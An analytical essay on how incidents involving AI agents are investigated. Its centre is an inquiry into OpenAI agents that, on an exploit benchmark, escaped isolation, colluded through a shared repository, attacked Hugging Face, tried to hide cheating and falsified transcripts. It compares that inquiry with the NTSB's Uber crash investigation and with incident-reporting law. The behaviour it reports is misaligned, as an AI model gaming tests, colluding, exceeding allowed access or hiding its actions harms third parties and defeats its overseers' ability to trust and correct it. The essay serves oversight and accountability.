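According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to keep track of incidents in which agents act against people's intentions. It also wants independent researchers to lead the investigations of the worst ones, or at least review them in depth. METR documented 44 such incidents in a May report.

METR's questions are about the agents' conduct and its root cause. On conduct, METR asks which models took part, under what conditions, and with which safeguards. It also asks how the models' reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded with each other, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. On the root cause, it asks whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the behavior, whether the behavior emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's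 planned remedies would deal with the cause.

To answer these questions, investigators would need to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts or the environments the agents worked in, interviews with staff, and permission to search the training data with a language model, for example to count how often similar incidents occurred there. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests ablations of the training data, which are the most expensive item on its list and the hardest to replace.

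METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months, so it also sees a use for narrower first inquiries that can establish basic facts sooner. OpenAI agreed to one such inquiry the day after METR published its proposal.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The result is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety research group Redwood Research.

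In early July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared software repository. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

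About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls the "highly-persistent internal model" (HPIM). The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices from the evening of July 29 to the evening of July 31. They returned on August 5 and 6 and on August 15 and 16, and published their report on August 26.

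OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the records the investigators read date from July 7 or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions:

- Which models took part, and what were they for?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they collaborate?
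- Did the benchmark contribute to their behavior?

OpenAI requested the last question. The other six resemble questions in METR's proposal.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. The investigators could state whether the redactions removed anything important, and they wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important beyond what the report notes. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

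| METR's proposal | The inquiry at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | Only GPT-5.6 Sol, about 5% of the agents |
| Read complete transcripts | About 1,300, most with small gaps |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers |
| Search the training data | Outside the scope |
| Retrain without some of the data | Outside the scope |
| Ask whether the incident was part of a pattern | Outside the scope |
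| Ask whether the agents would have done worse | Outside the scope |
| Assess the planned remedies | Outside the scope |

The investigators' lack of access to HPIM may be the most serious gap among the topics that were in scope. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that even its own researchers could not use it. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it prevented the kind of resampling that led Anthropic to revise its account of Mythos 5. If the model is only encrypted, OpenAI could presumably still allow such tests on an isolated network.

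### Which of OpenAI's statements the inquiry checked

Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report on the incident before it came out, and they had no mandate to check that report or OpenAI's earlier talk at the Black Hat security conference. But they could compare some of what OpenAI told them with the records.

OpenAI's date for the last meaningful attack, July 13, is well supported. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the agents' access that day, and the transcripts also show the agents losing access then.

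The investigators also checked whether they had most of the relevant transcripts. For the first two visits, OpenAI gave them about 285, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way can't show how common the misbehavior was among the agents, because it leaves out those that did nothing wrong. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for use of the main message board. The investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of each sender. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. A sample of 100 could hardly support a stronger claim, because the true share could be as low as 97% even if they had traced every message. Because many transcripts had gaps, the investigators estimate that they had a little over 90%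 of the activity.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke in mainly to find clues about how the benchmark scored them. This corrected the first public account, in which The Decoder, summarizing OpenAI's disclosure, reported that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

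This explanation is more convincing than Anthropic's July claim about what Mythos 5 believed, because it does not depend only on what the agents wrote. An agent that already has the answers has little reason to steal them. OpenAI could also test the explanation. If the false belief led to the attack, agents told that only the flag counts should submit the flag and stop.

Other statements by OpenAI remain unconfirmed. OpenAI said that June 26 was the first time a model gained administrator access to the repository, but the investigators had no mandate to check this. They also relied on OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted, although they saw no sign of redaction.

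Wijk and colleagues report that agents were already leaving each other messages in the repository on June 26. Heavy use by agents caused an outage on July 4, and OpenAI began a security investigation, paused some evaluations and switched to a fresh copy of the repository. It approved a restart on July 7, and agents were attacking Hugging Face within four days. The seven questions did not include whether OpenAI should have restarted. The scope also excluded the agents' break-ins to OpenAI's own systems after July 13 and any attacks on targets other than Hugging Face, although OpenAI has said that the agents compromised credentials on four other platforms. In October, METR published a separate test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which a METR employee and a Redwood employee found several new vulnerabilities in three weeks.

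The investigators also could not explain why a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on July 12. They suspect that some outside process shut the agents down. OpenAI's records of when it started and stopped each run would probably settle this.

### Did the benchmark contribute?

Wijk and colleagues think the benchmark contributed, because an impossible task drives an agent to search widely for ways to cheat. This causal claim could be tested quite well with OpenAI's data. Nobody gave out the impossible tasks on purpose, so which agents got one should have been close to random.

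Suppose 35% of all the agents had impossible tasks, but 80% of those that used the message board did. Then

rate with an impossible task / rate with a possible task = (80 / 35) / (20 / 65) ≈ 7.4.

An impossible task would have made an agent about 7.4 times as likely to use the board. But the agents also recruited one another, so an agent with a solvable task might have joined only because others had already set up the board. A tester would avoid this problem by counting the agents that tried to cheat before they read any messages.

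Even a large ratio would not show that the benchmark was the only cause. With tens of thousands of agents, several thousand must have had impossible tasks, but only about 1,200 agents in total used the board. The choice of model may have mattered more. If HPIM accounted for 95% of the agents in the attack but only half of those OpenAI started, the same calculation would show that HPIM agents were 19 times as likely to take part as agents running on other models. OpenAI could publish the number of agents it started on each model without revealing much about how it trains them.

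### Why training produced the behavior

The agreed scope excluded how this behavior arose in training. OpenAI also redacted some information about how it had trained and used HPIM, so readers have little evidence about what caused the behavior.

The report contains two clues to the models' behavior. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorized message boards since at least May 2026. OpenAI said in its Black Hat talk that this had happened during training. One researcher also noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why the models accepted assignments from each other.

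Training in collaboration might explain the message board but not the attack. The willingness to attack could have come from tasks that rewarded cheating, which is plausible given Anthropic's experiment with reward hacking.

OpenAI could begin with its training records, as it did with the goblins. For each task, it would compare the scores of agents that used a message board with those of agents that did not. If the board users scored higher, training would have made such boards more common. OpenAI would then take a checkpoint from before May and continue training it in four ways, with or without the collaborative tasks and with or without the tasks that could be solved by cheating. Each model would attempt ExploitGym on a network with no route to the outside. If only the model trained on both kinds of task organized an attack, neither kind would be enough on its own.

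The experiment would need several training runs of each kind and large groups of agents for each test, because a few dozen agents might never find one another. This would be expensive, but OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on this benchmark once before.

### Using a suspect model to read the evidence

The 1,300 transcripts were too long for three people to read, with many running to millions of tokens. If they averaged three million, one person working full-time would need about a century to read them all. OpenAI eventually let the investigators process up to 400 million tokens a minute, enough to run all that text through a model in about ten minutes.

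The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and they often had to rely on its conclusions because checking them by hand was so difficult. It made some serious mistakes, including leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When one agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project with an innocent description, its summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second copy of the model suggested that the first might have made the episode sound too serious, since the other agents had approved the change.

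The investigators noticed no case in which GPT-5.6 Sol lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have caught one. Having another company's model read the same transcripts would have been a useful check, although different models can share the same blind spots. The investigators could also have checked a random sample of the findings by hand. If they found no errors in a sample of 60, they could rule out with 95% confidence an error rate above 5%.

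The agents had also falsified parts of at least 7% of the transcripts, apparently in small tests, and the investigators could not rule out other changes they had missed.

### Hugging Face's own logs

Hugging Face's records matter because OpenAI did not create or select them, and because they predate OpenAI's explanation. According to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week after the trouble began to work out that its own models were responsible, and Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then.

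In its forensic analysis, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. That duration fits the inquiry's timeline, in which the first successful attack came early on July 11 and Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13.

A more demanding test would match individual actions. An investigator could take entries from Hugging Face's logs and look for the same actions in OpenAI's transcripts, much as Wijk and colleagues did with messages from the board. Suppose the transcripts contained 16,000 actions against Hugging Face and 15,000 of them also appeared among the 17,600 in the logs. Ecologists use a standard formula for this situation, which they developed to count animals from two rounds of trapping:

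estimated total = 17,600 × 16,000 / 15,000 ≈ 18,770.

The two sets of records together would contain 18,600 different actions, so about 170 would be missing from both. This estimate assumes that an action missing from one set is not more likely to be missing from the second. It would be too low if some actions were hard to detect in both places. The agents had also gained extensive access to Hugging Face's systems, so an investigator would need to know whether they could have reached the logs.

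Logs give little evidence of why an agent acted. A download of a private dataset looks the same in the logs whether the agent was looking for the answers or for clues about the scorer, so correcting the first account required the transcripts.

### How independent was the inquiry?

There is a good case that the inquiry was not independent. OpenAI set the dates, selected the transcripts, supplied the model that read them, and could redact the report. Three people spent six days on an incident that involved more than a thousand agents. METR also depends on AI companies for access, and says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew they might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this awareness affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They stand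 by their substantive conclusions.

The free use of OpenAI's models seems a smaller problem. It was worth about $400,000, while METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

OpenAI deserves credit for twice inviting the investigators back after they pointed out weaknesses in the data. Without those visits, the report would have depended on the 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected for signs of intrusion. This also shows how much the quality of the inquiry depended on OpenAI's willingness to cooperate. The narrow scope saved time, since the report came out only four weeks after the two sides agreed on terms.

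The inquiry is probably best described as an independent reading of evidence that OpenAI chose. The investigators were free enough to contradict the first account of the motive, but a different motive did OpenAI little harm. The inquiry's scope did not cover whether OpenAI should have restarted the tests, and a finding that it should not have could have been embarrassing.

### The agreement with Anthropic

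Anthropic offered more time and wider access than OpenAI did. On September 9, it announced that METR would investigate the four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which should help it judge whether the incidents were part of a pattern. Anthropic's employees are allowed to share confidential information with METR.

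The agreement may already have made Anthropic's account more complete, since the company found the fourth incident only while collecting transcripts for METR. But Anthropic looked for a single root cause in training and did not find one, and METR will need training records, and probably ablations, to do better. The two versions of Mythos 5 would be a good place to start, because Anthropic trained only one of them with the early alignment environments.

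METR does not appear to have published results yet. Eight weeks from the announcement was November 4. As of November 23, METR's list of updates did not include a report on these incidents, but this is weak evidence because the list also leaves out the August report on Hugging Face. METR may have extended the investigation or may still be writing it up.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) went further and announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, under a separate arrangement for assessing risks. Anthropic expects evaluators, among other things, to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial condition more easily than the operational one, since it can't study unreleased models unless companies let it.

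*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space, and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

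METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The redaction terms were broader, allowing Anthropic to redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it.

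An investigation into why training produced some behavior would probably have the same problem. The most useful evidence would be the training tasks, the rewards, and what happened when the company changed them. This is also some of the information competitors would most like to have.

### Disagreeing with the company in public

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show that an invited reviewer can criticize the company that invited it. In these reports, Anthropic argues that the risks from its models are acceptably low. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe through sabotage was very low, but found several of the supporting claims weak.

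In May, METR was more critical of another report, in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR wrote that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people used the model, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

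METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests had found that the model could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of them. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. A company's incident report can likewise identify the right cause without giving enough evidence to show that it is right.

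In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it disagreed with Anthropic about the company's own early warning threshold, and considered it plausible that the models had already crossed it.

These published disagreements are encouraging, but they may not be representative. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, but when a company has a veto, the public normally sees only the reviews it allows, and harsher ones might never appear. The October terms remove this problem for the work they cover.

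The UK AI Security Institute was in a stronger position when it examined Mythos 5, because it had run the tests itself and had its own records. It published its first report on the incident on August 4, eleven weeks before Anthropic published an analysis of the same runs. But to help settle its disagreement with Anthropic about why newer models behave better, the institute would need Anthropic to provide checkpoints from before and after the changes in training.

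## Accident investigators and regulators with legal power to see evidence

METR could read only what OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to show it, but the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can subpoena records and witnesses without a company's consent. The NTSB is an independent federal agency that investigates aviation, rail and some road accidents. Its inquiry into a fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018 is probably the best precedent for finding out why an AI system failed.

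### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee, the "vehicle operator", sat at the wheel and was supposed to take over if the software failed.

Uber gave investigators the car's recorded data and, at their request, a playback of what its sensors had registered. The investigators used both to build a timeline, which appears in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The table gives a shortened version.

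| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for Herzberg | Software's prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
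| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Partly in the car's path; plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; holds off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Sounds a warning and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator takes the wheel |

Two features of Uber's design account for much of this. Whenever the software relabeled an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so each new label reset its prediction of Herzberg's path, although she had been crossing the road the whole time. The design also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

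Under the other rule, the software waited one second after detecting a likely collision, without alerting the operator, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. It then braked hard only if it could still prevent the collision without exceeding a preset braking limit. Otherwise it sounded a warning and slowed the car gradually, even though harder braking would have softened the impact.

The timeline is detailed enough for a reader to test what the one-second wait cost. Police found that the car could decelerate at 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 meters per second squared. From 43.2 mph (19.3 meters per second), the distance it needed to stop was

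*v*² / 2*a* = 19.3² / (2 × 9.0) ≈ 20.7 meters.

Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 meters from the point of impact when the wait began. If it had braked then, it would have hit Herzberg at about 14 mph instead of 39, even allowing a 0.2-second delay for the brakes to reach full force.

The NTSB also had a more formal counterfactual from Volvo, which had built the car with its own emergency braking. That system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with it on. In the simulations, the car avoided her in 17 cases and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. This is useful evidence, though Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed.

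### Checking Uber's data and the operator's story

The NTSB relied on Uber for most of its data, much as METR relied on OpenAI. But the car's Volvo components had also recorded some of the same data, and investigators confirmed that the two sets of data on the car's motion agreed.

The Tempe investigators also had records that contradicted the operator. She told them that moments before the crash she had been using the tablet that displayed information about the self-driving system, but the tablet's log showed that she hadn't touched it for the last 19 minutes. Police obtained records from video-streaming companies, which showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the drive. The cabin video showed her looking down 23 times in the last three minutes. Investigators could compare her explanation with records that neither she nor Uber controlled, whereas Anthropic's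 first account of its July incidents relied on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

The inquiry also found that Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no manager responsible only for safety. Cameras recorded its operators, and managers said they spot-checked the video, but Uber couldn't document how often. Twenty-three minutes before the crash, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same road.

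The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators, and failure to guard against the inattention that automation encourages. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Several of these were causes under the "but for" test, so calling one of them the "probable cause" is partly a judgment. A reader who thinks the design was the main cause can argue that from the NTSB's evidence. Fortune (2019) reported that the board released more than 400 pages of reports and documents two weeks before it met to assign a cause.

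### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, the self-driving subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her and stopped. It then pulled forward 20 feet with her underneath, and Cruise did not fully share this with regulators or the media, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

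On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. According to Cruise, one reason the department gave was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review how it had dealt with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause.

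Quinn Emanuel's lawyers collected about 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. They found no intent to deceive and attributed the staff's omission of vital information to technical difficulties, bad decisions and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials. According to Davina News' *GM Cruise probe finds poor leadership at center of accident response*, the lawyers rejected the idea that showing officials a video excused Cruise from telling them all the relevant facts. Exponent found that the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact, so the car pulled over when it should have made an emergency stop.

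This review was serious but narrow, and it did not assess the safety of Cruise's cars. The lawyer Smith (2024) pointed out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's. Officials did not have to accept the result as final. Cruise noted in a state proceeding that a California judge had directed it to file the lawyers' report there, and Smart Cities Dive reported that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had opened their own investigations.

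Cruise gave an incomplete account even though it needed its permits to operate. An AI company that needs no permit for its chatbot risks less by leaving something out.

### What carries over to language models

Much of the NTSB's method would work for incidents involving AI agents. Investigators could build a timeline from transcripts and server logs, compare it with the victim's records, and ask what managers knew. An NTSB-style inquiry at OpenAI would have covered the decision to restart the tests on July 7, three days after the agents caused an outage.

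The classifications are harder to carry over to language models. Uber's software stored a label for Herzberg, and other code used that label to predict her path. The log entry "bicycle" therefore recorded a step in the process that led to the crash. A language model has no such entry for "this target is real". Its chain of thought may contain those words, but Mythos 5 often attacked even after writing that its target might be real.

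The NTSB also didn't have to explain why the software kept switching between labels, because the rules that engineers had written for handling the labels were enough to show why the car didn't stop in time. With Claude's blackmail or OpenAI's goblins, investigators would have to explain the learned behavior itself, which they couldn't do from even a perfect timeline.

Investigators of language models can repeat an agent's run by resampling, whereas the NTSB could not repeat the Tempe crash and had to settle for Volvo's simulation. Resampling requires a working copy of the model, so a power to demand documents is not enough.

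### Reporting a cause and letting officials check it

Laws on AI incidents can require a company to state a cause, or they can let officials inspect the evidence for it. A company can meet a requirement to state a cause with an explanation that nobody can test.

The EU has the strongest powers of inspection. Its AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. Since August 2, 2025, these companies have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay, and to include "relevant information" and possible corrective measures. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The Act doesn't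 explicitly require the report to explain the cause.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand a company's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that is not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint outside experts to do so. It can require access to the model through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A company that refuses or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

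In principle, this would let the Commission rerun an agent from a saved transcript and read the change history of a system prompt. It's less clear whether "technical means" includes old checkpoints or the reward settings from a training run, which matter most for learned behavior. The Commission can use these powers only to judge compliance or investigate systemic risk, so it couldn't investigate why Claude Code had become forgetful. The Act also exempts research and testing on models before they go on the market. OpenAI could argue that this exemption covers the unreleased model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, although copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, were also involved.

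The duty to state a cause comes from the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole Code, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the incident rules. Signatories promise to send the AI Office a root cause analysis that describes the outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguard failures. The first report is due within 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. A final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. The Code doesn't require companies to publish these reports.

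California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, is much weaker on causes. Developers of the largest models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The report doesn't have to include a cause or any logs, and it is exempt from the state's public records law. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

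New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect January 1, 2027. It shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Illinois has also enacted a law that includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). How much California's reports contain will depend partly on how officials run the system. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices to affect AI policy well beyond the state.

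| Rules | In force | Must the company state a cause? | Can officials inspect the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Not explicitly | Yes, including documents, the model and source code |
| EU Code of Practice | Since 2025, for signatories | Yes, a root cause analysis | Only through the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | No, only a short description | No special power |
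| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | No, only a short description | No general right to examine models or logs |

Most of the failures that companies explained in 2025 and 2026 would probably not trigger any of these duties. Goblins in a model's output and shorter reasoning are not harms as these laws define them, and Claude blackmailed only fictional people. The EU might treat Grok's antisemitic posts as a breach of fundamental rights, but the posts caused no death or injury that California's law would recognize.

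The break-ins of 2026 are closer to the threshold for mandatory reporting. The EU's reporting deadline for cybersecurity breaches seems to apply to them if the harm was serious enough. In California, the most likely category is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents tried to interfere with logs, but whether this showed a "materially" higher risk is debatable.

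The deadlines also start only when a company discovers an incident. Anthropic did not find its January 2026 break-in until August, so a reporting law could have led to an earlier report only if it had also required the company to search for incidents.

State attorneys general have broader powers that don't depend on these AI laws. In California and New York, for example, they can issue subpoenas when they suspect a violation of consumer protection law. After the attack on Hugging Face, 15 states told OpenAI to preserve evidence and 42 attorneys general opened a wider investigation, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. If they obtain OpenAI's records, they could learn more than they would under any of the four sets of rules in the table, but they are looking for violations of law and may stop once they find one.

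### The federal government's position in December 2026

The United States has no federal equivalent of the NTSB for AI. In an article that Common Dreams quoted, two experts, Arnold and Llerena, wrote that Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, but that "no government agency has both the mandate and expertise" to investigate the technical facts. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and work with outside groups such as METR.

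Congress can compel documents and testimony too, but so far its members have mostly written letters. In one, Representative Casar's office asked OpenAI when the agents first reached the internet and whether OpenAI or Hugging Face noticed the breach first. After OpenAI replied on August 31, the office objected that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for public release. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked whether OpenAI had restricted what METR and Redwood Research could see. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and complained that OpenAI had redacted "many important details" from its report, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

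Hawley then held a hearing on September 30. Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to testify. A committee can follow an invitation with a subpoena, which is much harder to decline.

The senators' main witness on the facts of the attack was instead METR's president, who knew them because OpenAI had given his colleagues access. Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, told them that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had done. He said the agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating and that the attack on Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of that larger effort, which matches what METR and Redwood had found. But Liu gives Painter's figure for the agents OpenAI started as about 10,000, while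 the investigators had written of tens of thousands. Any estimate of how likely an agent was to join the attack depends on that number, and only OpenAI's launch records can settle it.

Other witnesses proposed ways to reduce this dependence. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wanted Congress to make companies disclose their incident logs to third parties. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, suggested legally requiring "embedded evaluations", in which qualified outsiders have the same access as an employee throughout a model's development. Hobbhahn's proposal would help more with verifying causes, because an evaluator present during training could say which rewards the company had changed and when.

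The White House has relied on voluntary commitments. Several heads of leading AI companies have signed its "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a voluntary testing regime, according to LaCasse. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force then gave frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. An auditor might check whether a company reviews changes to its system prompts, which would be useful to know about xAI, but might not find out why a particular change produced a particular post. The company also chooses the auditor. A House bill from July would have the Commerce Department accredit auditors, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

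As of December 4, three larger proposals were pending in Congress. Hashim and colleagues compared them and found that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
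- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

The SAFE AI Act looks the most promising for checking causal claims, since officials inside the company could see records before anyone had written an explanation, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Under the MONITOR Act, a regulator could refuse to approve a company's next model until the company had explained the last incident. California had similar leverage over Cruise. All three bills focus mainly on whether a model is safe to release, and investigating a past failure takes different staff and evidence.

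OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory rules, including written notice when a model gets around security controls, according to The Next Web. Officials would learn of incidents under such a rule, but they would still need the power to inspect evidence to check OpenAI's explanation.

### What a lawsuit can obtain

Civil lawsuits are another way to get evidence. In the US, a case that gets past the early challenges can enter discovery, in which each side can demand relevant documents from the other, question its employees under oath, ask to inspect its computer systems, and subpoena people outside the case. A judge can punish a company that destroys or withholds evidence.

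On September 29, 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in California over the attack on Hugging Face. According to Liu, the group alleges that OpenAI violated the state's computer-access law and wants a court order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

LASST would need logs and transcripts to show that the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. It might also be able to ask for training records, because a court order of this kind concerns future conduct, and how likely OpenAI's agents are to do it again depends on why they did it the first time. LASST could ask for the instructions the agents received, staff messages about the July 7 restart, and records of any training tasks that had rewarded agents for cheating. OpenAI would probably object that the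 last request goes too far.

The case may never reach that stage. An advocacy group has to show that it is entitled to sue over an attack on someone else, and many cases that survive such challenges end in a settlement. Judges often let companies mark documents as confidential, so the plaintiff's lawyers may learn the cause without being allowed to tell anyone. Having lawyers run an internal investigation can sometimes shield it from discovery, which gives companies a reason to do so.

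Courts have nevertheless ordered AI companies to hand over large amounts of evidence. In January 2026, a judge upheld an order for OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, in the copyright litigation brought by the New York Times and other publishers. Similar samples from before and after a release could settle whether a behavior had become more common, a question Claude's users could only argue about.

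### Trade secrets, privacy, security and candor

Companies object that inspectors would learn trade secrets, but inspectors don't have to publish what they see, and the AI Act requires officials to keep it confidential. The NTSB did publish the exact braking limits in Uber's software, which it could do partly because those limits were central to the explanation. A reward signal that produced a harmful behavior would be just as central, but more valuable to a competitor. The likely compromise is that officials see the reward signal and the public sees only their conclusion, so readers would have to trust the officials instead of the company.

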